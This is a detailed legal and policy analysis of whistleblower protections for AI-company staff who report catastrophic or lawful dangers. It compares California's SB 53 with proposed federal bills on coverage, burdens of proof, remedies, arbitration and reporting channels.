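California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports and risk summaries, so it should know more than most agencies about what can go wrong. However, LawAI notes that it has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. It is also missing from SB 53's list of recipients for employees' reports of catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells the Office about a violation, but a covered employee who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no law to the Office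 alone might have no protection.

Adding the Office to the list would be easy, and employees' warnings would then at least reach the people who read the companies' own accounts of the same risks.

A report to the attorney general can still be useful, because the evidence may reveal a violation the employee had not noticed, such as a misleading statement about the risk. Either office can also pass an employee's report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed.

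New York has made reporting simpler. Laguerre (2026) reported in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, had invited AI workers to report unsafe conduct confidentially through a new website. In version A, Section 740 would probably protect an employee in New York who used the website, as long as they told a supervisor first or an exception applied. But the website gives the attorney general no new power to stop a lawful release.

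### Federal agencies

SB 53 also protects reports to "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term. A covered employee can therefore probably choose any federal agency, including one that can do nothing about the danger. LawAI wrote in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that lies about its safeguards, as in version B, and the FBI can investigate crimes, but neither has an obvious reason to open a case in version A.

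The federal government showed later in 2026 that it can restrict AI models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, and within days the Commerce Department ordered it suspended under an export-control directive, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

An employee with evidence about cyberattacks might therefore do well to tell the Commerce Department. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners who might misuse it, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that contributes to psychotic episodes among American users. No other agency clearly has the power to order that model's withdrawal.

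The usual proposal is to create one official channel for warnings about AI. LawAI recommends that any federal whistleblower law set up a hotline or a designated office. Staff would then not have to work out which agency was responsible, and their reports would be more likely to reach officials who understood them. LawAI would prefer to house it in an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI securely, and suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. That suggestion looks better after the events of June than it did when LawAI made it.

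If the officials who answered a hotline could not act on reports, staff would soon stop calling. The office running it should be able to question the company, demand the test results and send the evidence to any agency that can act, though it would not need authority to ban models. It should also have to tell the employee within a fixed time whether anyone is acting on the report. The EU's AI Office already promises feedback of this kind.

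LawAI suggests protecting only reports to that office, to keep companies' secrets safe. This would be risky if the office were slow, understaffed or under political pressure to leave AI companies alone. Employees whose reports it ignored would not be protected if they went to anyone else, so Congress, at least, should remain on the list of recipients.

### Congress

Congress is the only recipient on these lists that can outlaw a danger that is currently legal. Its committees can also summon executives and demand documents. The federal contractor statutes and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protect some reports to members of Congress, and the federal AI bill would also protect reports about lawful dangers. OpenAI's policy lets staff contact certain outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first.

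SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", but LawAI warns that this phrase may cover only agencies that carry out the law, and not members of Congress. A covered employee in California who wanted to tell a senator about a catastrophic danger would be safer if they told the attorney general first. The Act clearly protects that report, although the company might still claim that it fired them for telling the senator.

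Congress is also slow. A member can write to a company the day after receiving a report but cannot order the company to delay a release, and new legislation may take years. Congress is therefore better suited to warnings about how a company generally tests its models than to warnings about a release planned for the following week.

### Lawyers and outside experts

AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern with anyone, including their own company. A lawyer can work out which laws apply, check the employee's contracts and explain how to document the problem without breaking the law. Lawyers must also keep what they hear confidential. But SB 53 does not list them as recipients, and the federal immunity for sharing trade secrets with an attorney requires a suspected violation of law.

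A lawyer usually cannot say whether a test result is alarming. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets staff put such questions to independent experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. An evaluator could ask whether a certain kind of test is good evidence that a model can attack a power grid, without naming the model or describing the results.

This works best when the doubt is about general science. An expert asked whether one company's safeguards are strong enough may need to see the evidence, and an employee who hands it over might lose their job. OpenAI's policy, for example, treats unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct.

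In 2026 OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing the three researchers, whose work had involved an outside evaluator. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers, and the facts are still disputed. But his concern is reasonable even if OpenAI is right about this case, because a company that writes the confidentiality rules, investigates the breach and chooses the punishment has many opportunities to treat a critic harshly.

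### The press and the public

The Right to Warn letter asked companies to tolerate public disclosure after other channels had failed. The argument for this is stronger for lawful dangers than for crimes, because someone who reports a crime can expect the authorities to have power over it, while someone who reports a lawful danger may use every official channel correctly and find that nobody can act. Publicity might then be the only way to change the company's mind.

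The complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's exit agreements has led to no announced action, but within a week of the Vox report on them, OpenAI promised not to take away former staff's vested equity. Transformer observes that many of the biggest stories in technology have come from insiders, including Frances Haugen, who revealed internal Facebook documents.

Publicity can also backfire by leaving fewer people inside the company working on the danger, even as the public learns more about it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which employees speak out and the company responds by breaking up their team and announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

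American law gives private-sector staff little protection when they go to the press. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists as recipients, and LawAI notes that SB 53 makes no exception even for imminent danger. The EU protects public disclosure of breaches under certain conditions, which OpenAI's policy sets out in an appendix for its European staff. Elsewhere, the policy lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. OpenAI might therefore be free to fire an engineer in San Francisco for giving a newspaper evidence of a breach, but not an engineer in Dublin who did the same.

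The financial risk can be severe too. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director, from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it, and she could owe $50,000 for each breach. Meta sought the ruling under a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left.

However, companies have a serious case against public disclosure. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and said it banned revealing them because its technology is important to national security. An agency can keep a jailbreaking method confidential, but a newspaper would reveal it to the people most likely to use it. Nobody can withdraw the information after publication, even if the employee misunderstood the test.

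These objections apply much more strongly to some disclosures than to others. In version A, the employee could tell a journalist that the company released a model after its own evaluators found that it could help cripple infrastructure. That would embarrass the company and might hurt its sales, but unlike publishing the prompts that defeat the safeguards, it would not teach anyone how to carry out an attack.

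A law could reflect this difference by protecting a public warning only if it left out details that would materially help someone cause harm. It could also require the employee to report to an agency first and wait a set time for a response, except in emergencies. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) would go further and protect the warning whatever channel the employee chose. That is right for warnings to government, since an employee who picks the wrong agency has usually done no harm. It seems too broad for warnings to the press, because the choice of audience can itself create the danger.

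If agencies have no power over lawful dangers, a rule that lets staff go public when an agency fails to act could make going public the normal outcome. Companies that want to avoid this have a reason to support giving an agency enough power to handle reports privately.

### Can whistleblowers replace safety rules?

Some supporters of whistleblower protection worry that legislators will pass it instead of regulating AI. Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represented Haugen, makes this argument in Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025). She traces the approach to the COVID-19 pandemic, when Colorado protected workers who raised safety concerns because the law could not keep up with the emergency. When Alexander wrote, Congress was considering both the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. If both had passed, staff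 would have had a right to report dangers that states could not regulate.

Alexander mainly objects that this is unfair and possibly dangerous. Companies have invested more than $100 billion in building AI products quickly, and standing in their way is a lot to ask of individual employees. A whistleblower may never work in the industry again after reporting a fault that a safety inspector would report as a routine part of the job.

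LawAI sees whistleblower laws mainly as a cheap way for the government to gather information before it regulates, so that it can regulate better. Suppose staff at three companies separately tell an agency that managers cut short the testing of safeguards to meet release dates. Legislators would then have good grounds to require a minimum testing period, which they might never have thought of otherwise. Once that rule existed, an employee who reported a test shorter than the minimum would be reporting a violation, and an attorney general could act on it.

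The two positions are compatible, and Alexander wants both whistleblower protection and clear regulation. But whistleblowers can't supply all the information a government needs. Officials learn about a danger through whistleblowing only if an employee notices it, understands it and is willing to take a personal risk, so a year without reports might mean that the models are safe or that staff are too afraid to report problems.

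The information may also be poorest from the companies that pose the most danger. A company with a large safety team has many people who could find a problem and report it, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If a company never runs the evaluation in the test case, its employees will have no results to report, however well the law protects them. Only a rule requiring companies to test their models can fix that.

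## Deciding who is protected, how retaliation is proved and what it costs

The employee in the test case works directly for the AI company. Companies also pay outside specialists to run such evaluations, and SB 53 would not protect a specialist who reported the same results, however dangerous the model was. Early drafts would have protected these contractors, but the California legislature removed them and most employees from the bill's protections about a week before passing it in September 2025.

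### How California narrowed its protection

In April 2025 the bill protected any employee of a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. Legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September. The final text protects reports of catastrophic danger only if they come from a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This excludes auditors and outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) pointed out before the vote.

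AI companies had asked for something like this. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had pressed the staff of State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly against the companies.

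Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected in a joint letter to any special whistleblower rule for AI. They argued that existing law was enough, and cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". But the Act protects such reports only if they also reveal fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

It is still unclear who wrote the new definition. Wiener said he could not recall the details. His spokesman said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. When the newspaper asked for legislative records, a Senate committee released letters from lobbyists and campaigners but withheld any direct communications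 with Wiener. Two groups that had supported early drafts, the Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, said they regretted the result.

Gandhi's reasonable concern about trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude particular people. A contractor who tests a model already knows its secrets, and SB 53 protects only reports to officials and to certain people inside the company. Covering the contractor would not have protected them if they told a newspaper or a rival. The concern about unfair use is stronger, since a larger group will include more people with poor judgement or a grievance. But the Act requires reasonable cause for a report, which should exclude most of their complaints.

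### Which employees count

It is unclear exactly how many employees the definition covers. LawAI thinks it probably includes most people whose work relates in some way to AI safety. Anyone who works on information security, for example, is arguably responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, because these include unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes certain harms. On a narrower reading, the definition covers only the safety team, or only those members of it who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects a court may have to decide.

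The evaluators in the test case would qualify on almost any reading. An engineer who maintained the servers for the evaluation and happened to see the results might not. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, might not have qualified either, since the company could have argued that forecasting a risk is different from being responsible for it. Companies also write their own job descriptions, so a company could limit how many employees are covered by assigning formal responsibility for these risks to a small team. It could also move an evaluator it distrusted to another team before they reported anything.

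Under SB 53, an employee whose job is to prevent critical safety incidents can report a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, because the law's list of incidents describes the employee's job and not what the employee may report. Some critics have read the definition as stricter than it is. The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 mostly protects warnings only after someone has suffered harm, because three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) makes a similar criticism. When a reporter asked Wiener about this, he answered that protection would apply "before or after", which seems right.

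One argument for protecting only the people responsible for safety is that, as LawAI notes, they are likely to be the best judges of a risk, so their reports should be better informed. That would justify giving their reports priority, but not letting a company fire a recruiter or an accountant who comes across an alarming test result and passes it on, especially if the safety team is afraid to report it.

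### Outside evaluators

Excluding outsiders matters more as companies give them more access. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who come from other organisations and have "employee-like access". According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company planned for such evaluators to verify its safety practices and report incidents. They may learn as much about a dangerous model as the company's staff. But if they report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, SB 53 gives them no claim against the company.

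A company could punish an outside evaluator without firing them. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it can suspend the evaluator's account or withdraw their access under its terms of service. It could also decline to renew a contract with the evaluator's employer, which might then be reluctant to hire anyone outspoken.

The proposed U.S. AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover independent contractors, but it may not cover embedded evaluators. The Senate bill defines an employer as someone who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. If an AI company pays a testing organisation, and the organisation pays the evaluator, the AI company could argue that it does not employ the evaluator. If that argument succeeded, the bill would bar the testing organisation from retaliating, but not the company with the dangerous model.

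Unpaid testers have an even weaker case. An academic who gets free access to a model in return for testing it could argue that the access is compensation, but a court might well disagree.

The table assumes that each person has good grounds for reporting a catastrophic danger from a frontier developer's model and reports it to a suitable official.

| Who makes the report | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
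|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the company's staff | Protected | Protected |
| Information security engineer on the staff | Probably protected | Protected |
| Recruiter on the staff who sees the test results | Probably not | Protected |
| Former safety evaluator | Unclear | Protected |
| Freelance red-teamer whom the company pays | Not unless a court treats them as an employee | Protected |
| Evaluator whom an outside testing organisation employs | Not protected | Unclear |
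| Academic who tests the model without pay | Not protected | Probably not |

A better rule would protect anyone who learns of a danger through their work with a company, whoever pays them, much as the EU's whistleblower directive does. It should also state that withdrawing access can be retaliation. A company could still cut off a tester who broke its rules, as long as it would have done the same to someone who broke them in the same way but reported nothing.

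### Which companies count

SB 53's whistleblower clause applies only to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer operations than that (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). This is awkward for a law meant to cover the developers of the most advanced models.

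Anthropic's staff may still be protected, because a company qualifies if even one of its models exceeds the threshold, and the statement covers only "most" models. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's largest models could therefore have exceeded it. Once a company qualifies, its covered employees can also report dangers from its smaller models, because the whistleblower clause refers to foundation models in general. But if no model had exceeded the threshold, the clause would not apply to Anthropic, even though it builds some of the most capable models in the world.

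OpenAI more clearly exceeds the threshold. Our World in Data, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at about 940 septillion operations, more than nine times the threshold. The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate.

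Employees may not know whether their company qualifies. Companies usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Frontier developers must either display a notice of rights in the workplace or send one to covered employees every year, so a company that provides the notice presumably believes the law applies to it. A missing notice doesn't show that a company is exempt, because the company may be breaking the law.

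The legislature expected the threshold to become outdated. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that as training became more efficient, a developer might need less computing power to create a model capable of catastrophic harm. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definition every year, but only the legislature can make them.

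凤凰网 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, the level the EU already uses. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the higher threshold had kept the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes the company trains models more efficiently.

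Whistleblower protection may not need a computing threshold at all. A threshold makes sense for SB 53's reporting duties, since writing safety frameworks and risk summaries could be a real burden for a small company, but a ban on retaliation takes very little effort to obey. California's section 1102.5 and the general statutes of New York and Illinois apply without any computing test, and the federal bill would too. A start-up that builds a dangerous biological model with a hundredth of the threshold computing power should not be free to fire the scientist who reports it.

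### Proving why someone lost their job

An employer rarely writes down that it fired someone for making a report. SB 53 therefore divides the burden of proof between the two sides, in the text on FindLaw:

1. The employee must show by "a preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely than not, that retaliation for the report was a contributing factor in the punishment.
2. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even if the employee had reported nothing.

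Suppose a company that was cutting jobs fired an evaluator who had missed two deadlines and whose report to the attorney general had angered a manager. If the jury finds that the report probably played some part in the firing, even if it wasn't the main reason, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the evaluator anyway. That standard is usually described as showing that something is highly probable. If the jurors thought there was a 60% chance that the evaluator would have been fired for the missed deadlines alone, the company would lose, though it would have won under the ordinary standard.

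In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc*, Justice Kruger explained that this two-step test has applied to California's general whistleblower statute since 2003. Some courts had kept using an older test, under which the employer only had to offer a legitimate reason and the employee then had to prove that it was a pretext. Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, said his supervisor had told him to spoil slow-selling paint by tinting it the wrong colour, so that the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. He complained, and the company later fired him, citing poor performance. In 2022 the California Supreme Court held that he did not have to disprove the company's reason.

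The US Supreme Court considered a similar question under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in Murray v. UBS Securities (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that leaders of the trading desk had pressed him to skew his reports in favour of the bank's business, and UBS soon fired him. A jury found for Murray, but the Second Circuit threw out the verdict because he had not proved that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not need to prove this.

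A manager at an AI company might, without any ill will, treat an evaluator worse after a report because the manager believes colleagues no longer trust the evaluator enough to work with them. The report would still be the cause of that treatment, and under Murray the evaluator does not also have to show that the manager was hostile.

In February 2025, however, 13 years after Murray lost his job, the Second Circuit ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him, but the court held that the report must have actually contributed to that decision.

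The federal AI bill uses the same test, but perhaps only for complaints that employees file with the Labor Department. It applies the aviation whistleblower statute's burdens of proof to those complaints but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not expressly apply them to cases that go to court. A company could argue that an employee in court must meet the ordinary, harder test and show that the report was a decisive reason for the firing. Congress probably did not mean to make a claim harder to prove because the Labor Department was slow to act on it, and it could remove the doubt by copying one sentence from Sarbanes-Oxley.

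#### The OpenAI dismissal of January 2026

Retaliation can be hard to prove even with a favourable test. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and it denies that her objections had anything to do with it. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation.

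If a whistleblower law protected her objections, the short time between them and her firing would help her case, because a company that tolerates someone for years and fires them just after a complaint needs to explain the timing. But timing alone can't prove retaliation. If it could, an employee who expected to be fired for misconduct could gain protection by quickly reporting a danger.

The complaint against her may have been the whole reason for the firing, or an excuse for it. It is also possible that the complaint was sincere but OpenAI would have only warned a less troublesome executive. The contributing factor test makes the most difference in that last situation. She would not have to show that the complaint was false, only that her objections probably made the punishment harsher. OpenAI would then have to show that it would very likely have fired her anyway.

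The most useful evidence would be the date on which the male employee complained, what the people who decided to fire her knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of similar conduct. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence and has a legitimate reason to keep some of it private, because the male employee is also entitled to confidentiality. A lawsuit could force the company to hand over its documents.

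A legislature can make employers' motives easier to investigate. For example, it could require companies to keep records of comparable disciplinary cases, or to give a written reason whenever they dismiss someone who made a safety report in the past year. A false reason is easier to disprove if the company had to commit to it when it dismissed the person.

### What a successful claim is worth

An employee who wins under SB 53 can recover legal fees, but Luskin points out that the Act does not mention back pay, compensation or punitive damages (extra damages that punish the wrongdoer). Luskin expects further litigation over what employees can claim. LawAI is more confident that employees who sue can get damages. The Act preserves remedies "available under all other laws of this state", which most naturally includes a common-law claim for dismissal against public policy. Employees can win damages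 through that claim, and SB 53 should strengthen it for covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, because the Act expressly forbids companies from firing them for it.

The government penalty for retaliation is very small. LawAI notes that California's Labor Commissioner can impose up to $10,000 for each violation of the state's whistleblower protections. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten minutes. The same company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to publish a safety document. Government penalties alone therefore give it much more reason to publish the document on time than to avoid firing an employee who says the document is wrong.

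SB 53's most valuable remedy may be the temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. To get one, the employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law. The court must also consider whether refusing the order would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The company cannot suspend an injunction merely by appealing. An evaluator might therefore get back to work before a dangerous release, rather than win compensation years after it. The company may still discipline the evaluator for unrelated conduct, but in a case like the one at OpenAI, the two sides would disagree about what was unrelated.

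The federal bill offers much fuller remedies. Employees would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the Department had not made a final decision within 180 days.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A lawsuit | A complaint to the Labor Department |
| Return to the job | Possible through an injunction | Required, with the same seniority |
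| Lost pay | Not specified | Twice the amount, with interest |
| Other compensation | Not specified | Required |
| Legal fees | The court may award them | Required |
| Agreements that force staff into arbitration | Allowed | Not enforceable |

Suppose an evaluator who earned $400,000 a year wins a retaliation case after 18 months without work. The lost pay is $600,000, so under the federal bill the company would owe $1.2 million plus interest and the evaluator's legal costs, and would have to offer the job back. A large AI company could easily pay this, but the award is large enough that the evaluator could afford to sue and a lawyer would have a good reason to take the case.

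Sayidali and colleagues explain that equity makes up a large share of pay at many leading AI companies, and that staff at private companies often depend on company-organised sales to cash in their shares. A company could therefore punish a former employee by leaving them out of the next sale. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which may cover this, but a court might consider the value of private shares too speculative to compensate. Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that explicitly counts taking back equity as retaliation. That sentence could sensibly mention exclusion from share sales too.

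Under the bill, employees must complain to the Labor Department before they can sue, and the aviation procedure that the bill adopts gives them only 90 days to do so. Some may miss this deadline because they rely on the bill's longer limits for suing, which are six years after the retaliation or three years after learning the relevant facts. An engineer who spent four months looking for another job before consulting a lawyer could have no claim. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days for the complaint, and Congress could easily allow at least as long here.

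#### Arbitration

Many employment contracts require arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury. Hearings are usually confidential, and rights of appeal are limited. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, while the federal bill would not let a company use one to keep a whistleblower out of court.

Arbitration can be cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, and some employees may prefer it. But its privacy is a particular drawback when the dispute is about danger. An arbitrator might award the fired employee in the test case as much money as a court would, without anyone else learning why. A trial would bring the evaluation to public attention and might show legislators that the law needed changing.

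California could not easily have protected whistleblowers from forced arbitration. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit struck down the state's ban on making workers sign arbitration agreements, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides it. Congress can make exceptions to that Act, so this protection probably has to come from federal law.

Private arbitration also makes it hard to know how SB 53 is working, because claims that go to arbitration may never become public. Courts have had little time to interpret the whistleblower clause, section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which has applied only since January 2026. The attorney general's annual summaries will describe employees' reports of danger but not what happened to their careers afterwards.

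### Should the government pay whistleblowers?

Remedies for retaliation can at best restore what the employee lost. Some programmes go further and pay people whose information leads to a penalty. Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker argue in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* that an AI programme should do this too.

Beri and Baker randomly chose 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. They researched each one for roughly 90 to 180 minutes, using news reports, interviews and academic work, and recorded up to 58 facts about it.

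At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. The evidence was unclear in three more cases, so the share could be as high as 67%. Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, though it helped a few.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seemed to have moral reasons for reporting. Money played a part in eight cases and a grudge in at least ten. Many had more than one motive. People like to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at what the whistleblower stood to gain.

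An AI employee cannot use these figures to predict what will happen to them, because the sample contains only people who became well known and whose reports succeeded. Retaliation may have made some of them famous, since a dismissal is more newsworthy than a manager fixing the problem. Anonymous whistleblowers are probably under-represented because they are less likely to become well known. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. The study is better evidence that retaliation is common in serious public disputes than that most whistleblowers suffer it.

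The 27% figure probably understates the effect money could have, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The evidence is mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives. Beri and Baker recommend awards at least as generous as those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays 10% to 30% of the penalty that results from a tip.

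#### Why a share of the penalty fails for lawful dangers

An award of this kind depends on a penalty, and a penalty depends on a violation. In version B of the test case, a regulator might fine the company for its false announcement, and the employee could receive a share. In version A there is no fine to share, so the employee receives no award despite taking the same risk to warn about the same model.

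Such a system could distract people from the worst dangers. An engineer who knew about both a small accounting fraud and a model that could help cripple a power grid would have a financial reason to spend time documenting the fraud.

The awards would not be large either under a law like SB 53, where the maximum penalty is $1 million. Even if the state imposed the maximum, a share of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo risked equity worth several times as much. Most tips earn nothing. In its 2024 financial year, the Securities and Exchange Commission received roughly 25,000 tips and complaints and made awards to 47 people.

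The obvious replacement is a fixed award from a public fund. An AI office could pay it when a report revealed a substantial and specific danger that the office did not already know about, whether or not anyone had broken the law. Software companies do something similar with bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find security flaws. The flaws usually break no law, and the payment depends on how serious they are.

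An office that paid awards for reports of lawful dangers would have to judge how grave each danger was without a court's finding to rely on, and some employees would exaggerate. Beri and Baker warn that an award should always be smaller than the penalty, or else a company and an employee could agree to break the law, collect the award and share the profit. A lawful danger carries no penalty, so any award would be too large by this rule. The office would need to keep awards well below what it costs a company to delay or withdraw a model, and to refuse payment to anyone who had deliberately helped create the danger.

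It may be better to spend most of the money on reducing what reporting costs employees. If the great majority of whistleblowers already have moral reasons to speak, others may stay silent more from fear of losing their income than for lack of a prize. A fund could pay for an independent lawyer before an employee reports, then replace part of their salary while a retaliation claim is pending. These payments would not depend on a violation of the law and would give employees little reason to invent a danger.

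Foreign staff would need further protection, because an engineer who loses a job in the United States may also lose the right to stay. Beri and Baker suggest offering whistleblowers S visas, which the government grants to informants who help with investigations into crime or terrorism. An engineer who reported a danger that broke no law would probably not qualify. Congress would have to create a different visa or let the engineer stay until the retaliation claim was over.

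## Choosing between the bills in Congress

In 2026 Congress had four main proposals that would affect AI staff who report dangers. Two of them, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence bill, would probably protect the employee in version A of the test case. The other two, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, are much broader AI safety bills that would displace some of the state laws AI staff now rely on.

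### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His co-sponsors included the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley and the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led the House version.

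The Act would probably protect the employee in version A because it covers a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Specialists generally like it. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls it the "gold standard" for federal legislation on AI whistleblowers, and the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, campaigns for it. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it already does most of what a strong law should, and proposes changes in five areas: the subjects of reports, the people covered, penalties, remedies and reporting channels.

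The case for penalties is that the Act would make silencing agreements unenforceable but would not punish companies for using them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office as evidence that such agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues would let a regulator penalise companies for imposing them, as the SEC already can. One of the SEC's cases in its 2024 financial year ended in an $18 million penalty.

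These changes would improve the Act, but none is essential in version A. Even if Congress passed the Act unchanged, the employee would be much better off than under current federal law.

Whistleblower protection probably appeals to both parties because they can support it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A senator who worries about foreign spies can support the Act because it protects staff who report weak security, and one who worries about children using chatbots can support it for its public health clause. The Act also doesn't require anyone to get a licence or stop selling a model.

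### The amendment to the defence bill

Most bills never leave committee, so sponsors often try to attach them to a larger bill that Congress is likely to pass. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered Senate amendment 6115, which has nearly the same protections as Grassley's original bill, to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence policy bill that Congress passes almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers independent contractors.

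The House and Senate can still drop an amendment when they negotiate a final text. It is unclear whether this one is in the compromise bill of December 2026. If it is, and the bill becomes law, the employee in version A would probably have, for the first time, federal protection that doesn't depend on the company having a government contract.

In 2026, the House also took up H.R. 5578, a separate bill on whistleblowers who work for federal contractors. According to the Congressional Record, its supporters used a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. If Congress amends the contractor statutes, it could easily add a sentence saying that a danger to the public need not concern the company's contract for the report to be protected. That would settle the hardest question about those statutes for AI staff, though only at companies that work for the government.

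### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before formally introducing it. The draft would require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. Section 113 would protect whistleblowers.

Commentators disagree about that section. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, calls the section's protections "well thought-out", but Bullock calls the lack of effective protection "a serious defect".

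The post and Bullock mostly judge different things: Bullock is concerned with what staff may report, while the post praises section 113 for whom it covers and what they could win. The section applies to current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry, protects reports to supervisors, offers double back pay and prevents companies from forcing whistleblowers into arbitration. It also has no expiry date, whereas the draft's audit requirements would lapse after three years.

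On that question, the text mostly supports Bullock. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. It copies much of Grassley's bill but leaves out his clause about a substantial and specific danger. Version B would qualify because deceiving customers about a model's safety breaks the Federal Trade Commission Act, but Version A would not because the employee has no violation to report.

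However, section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees. One of those paragraphs covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Bullock doesn't discuss this cross-reference, but the employee in version A could make a reasonable argument from it.

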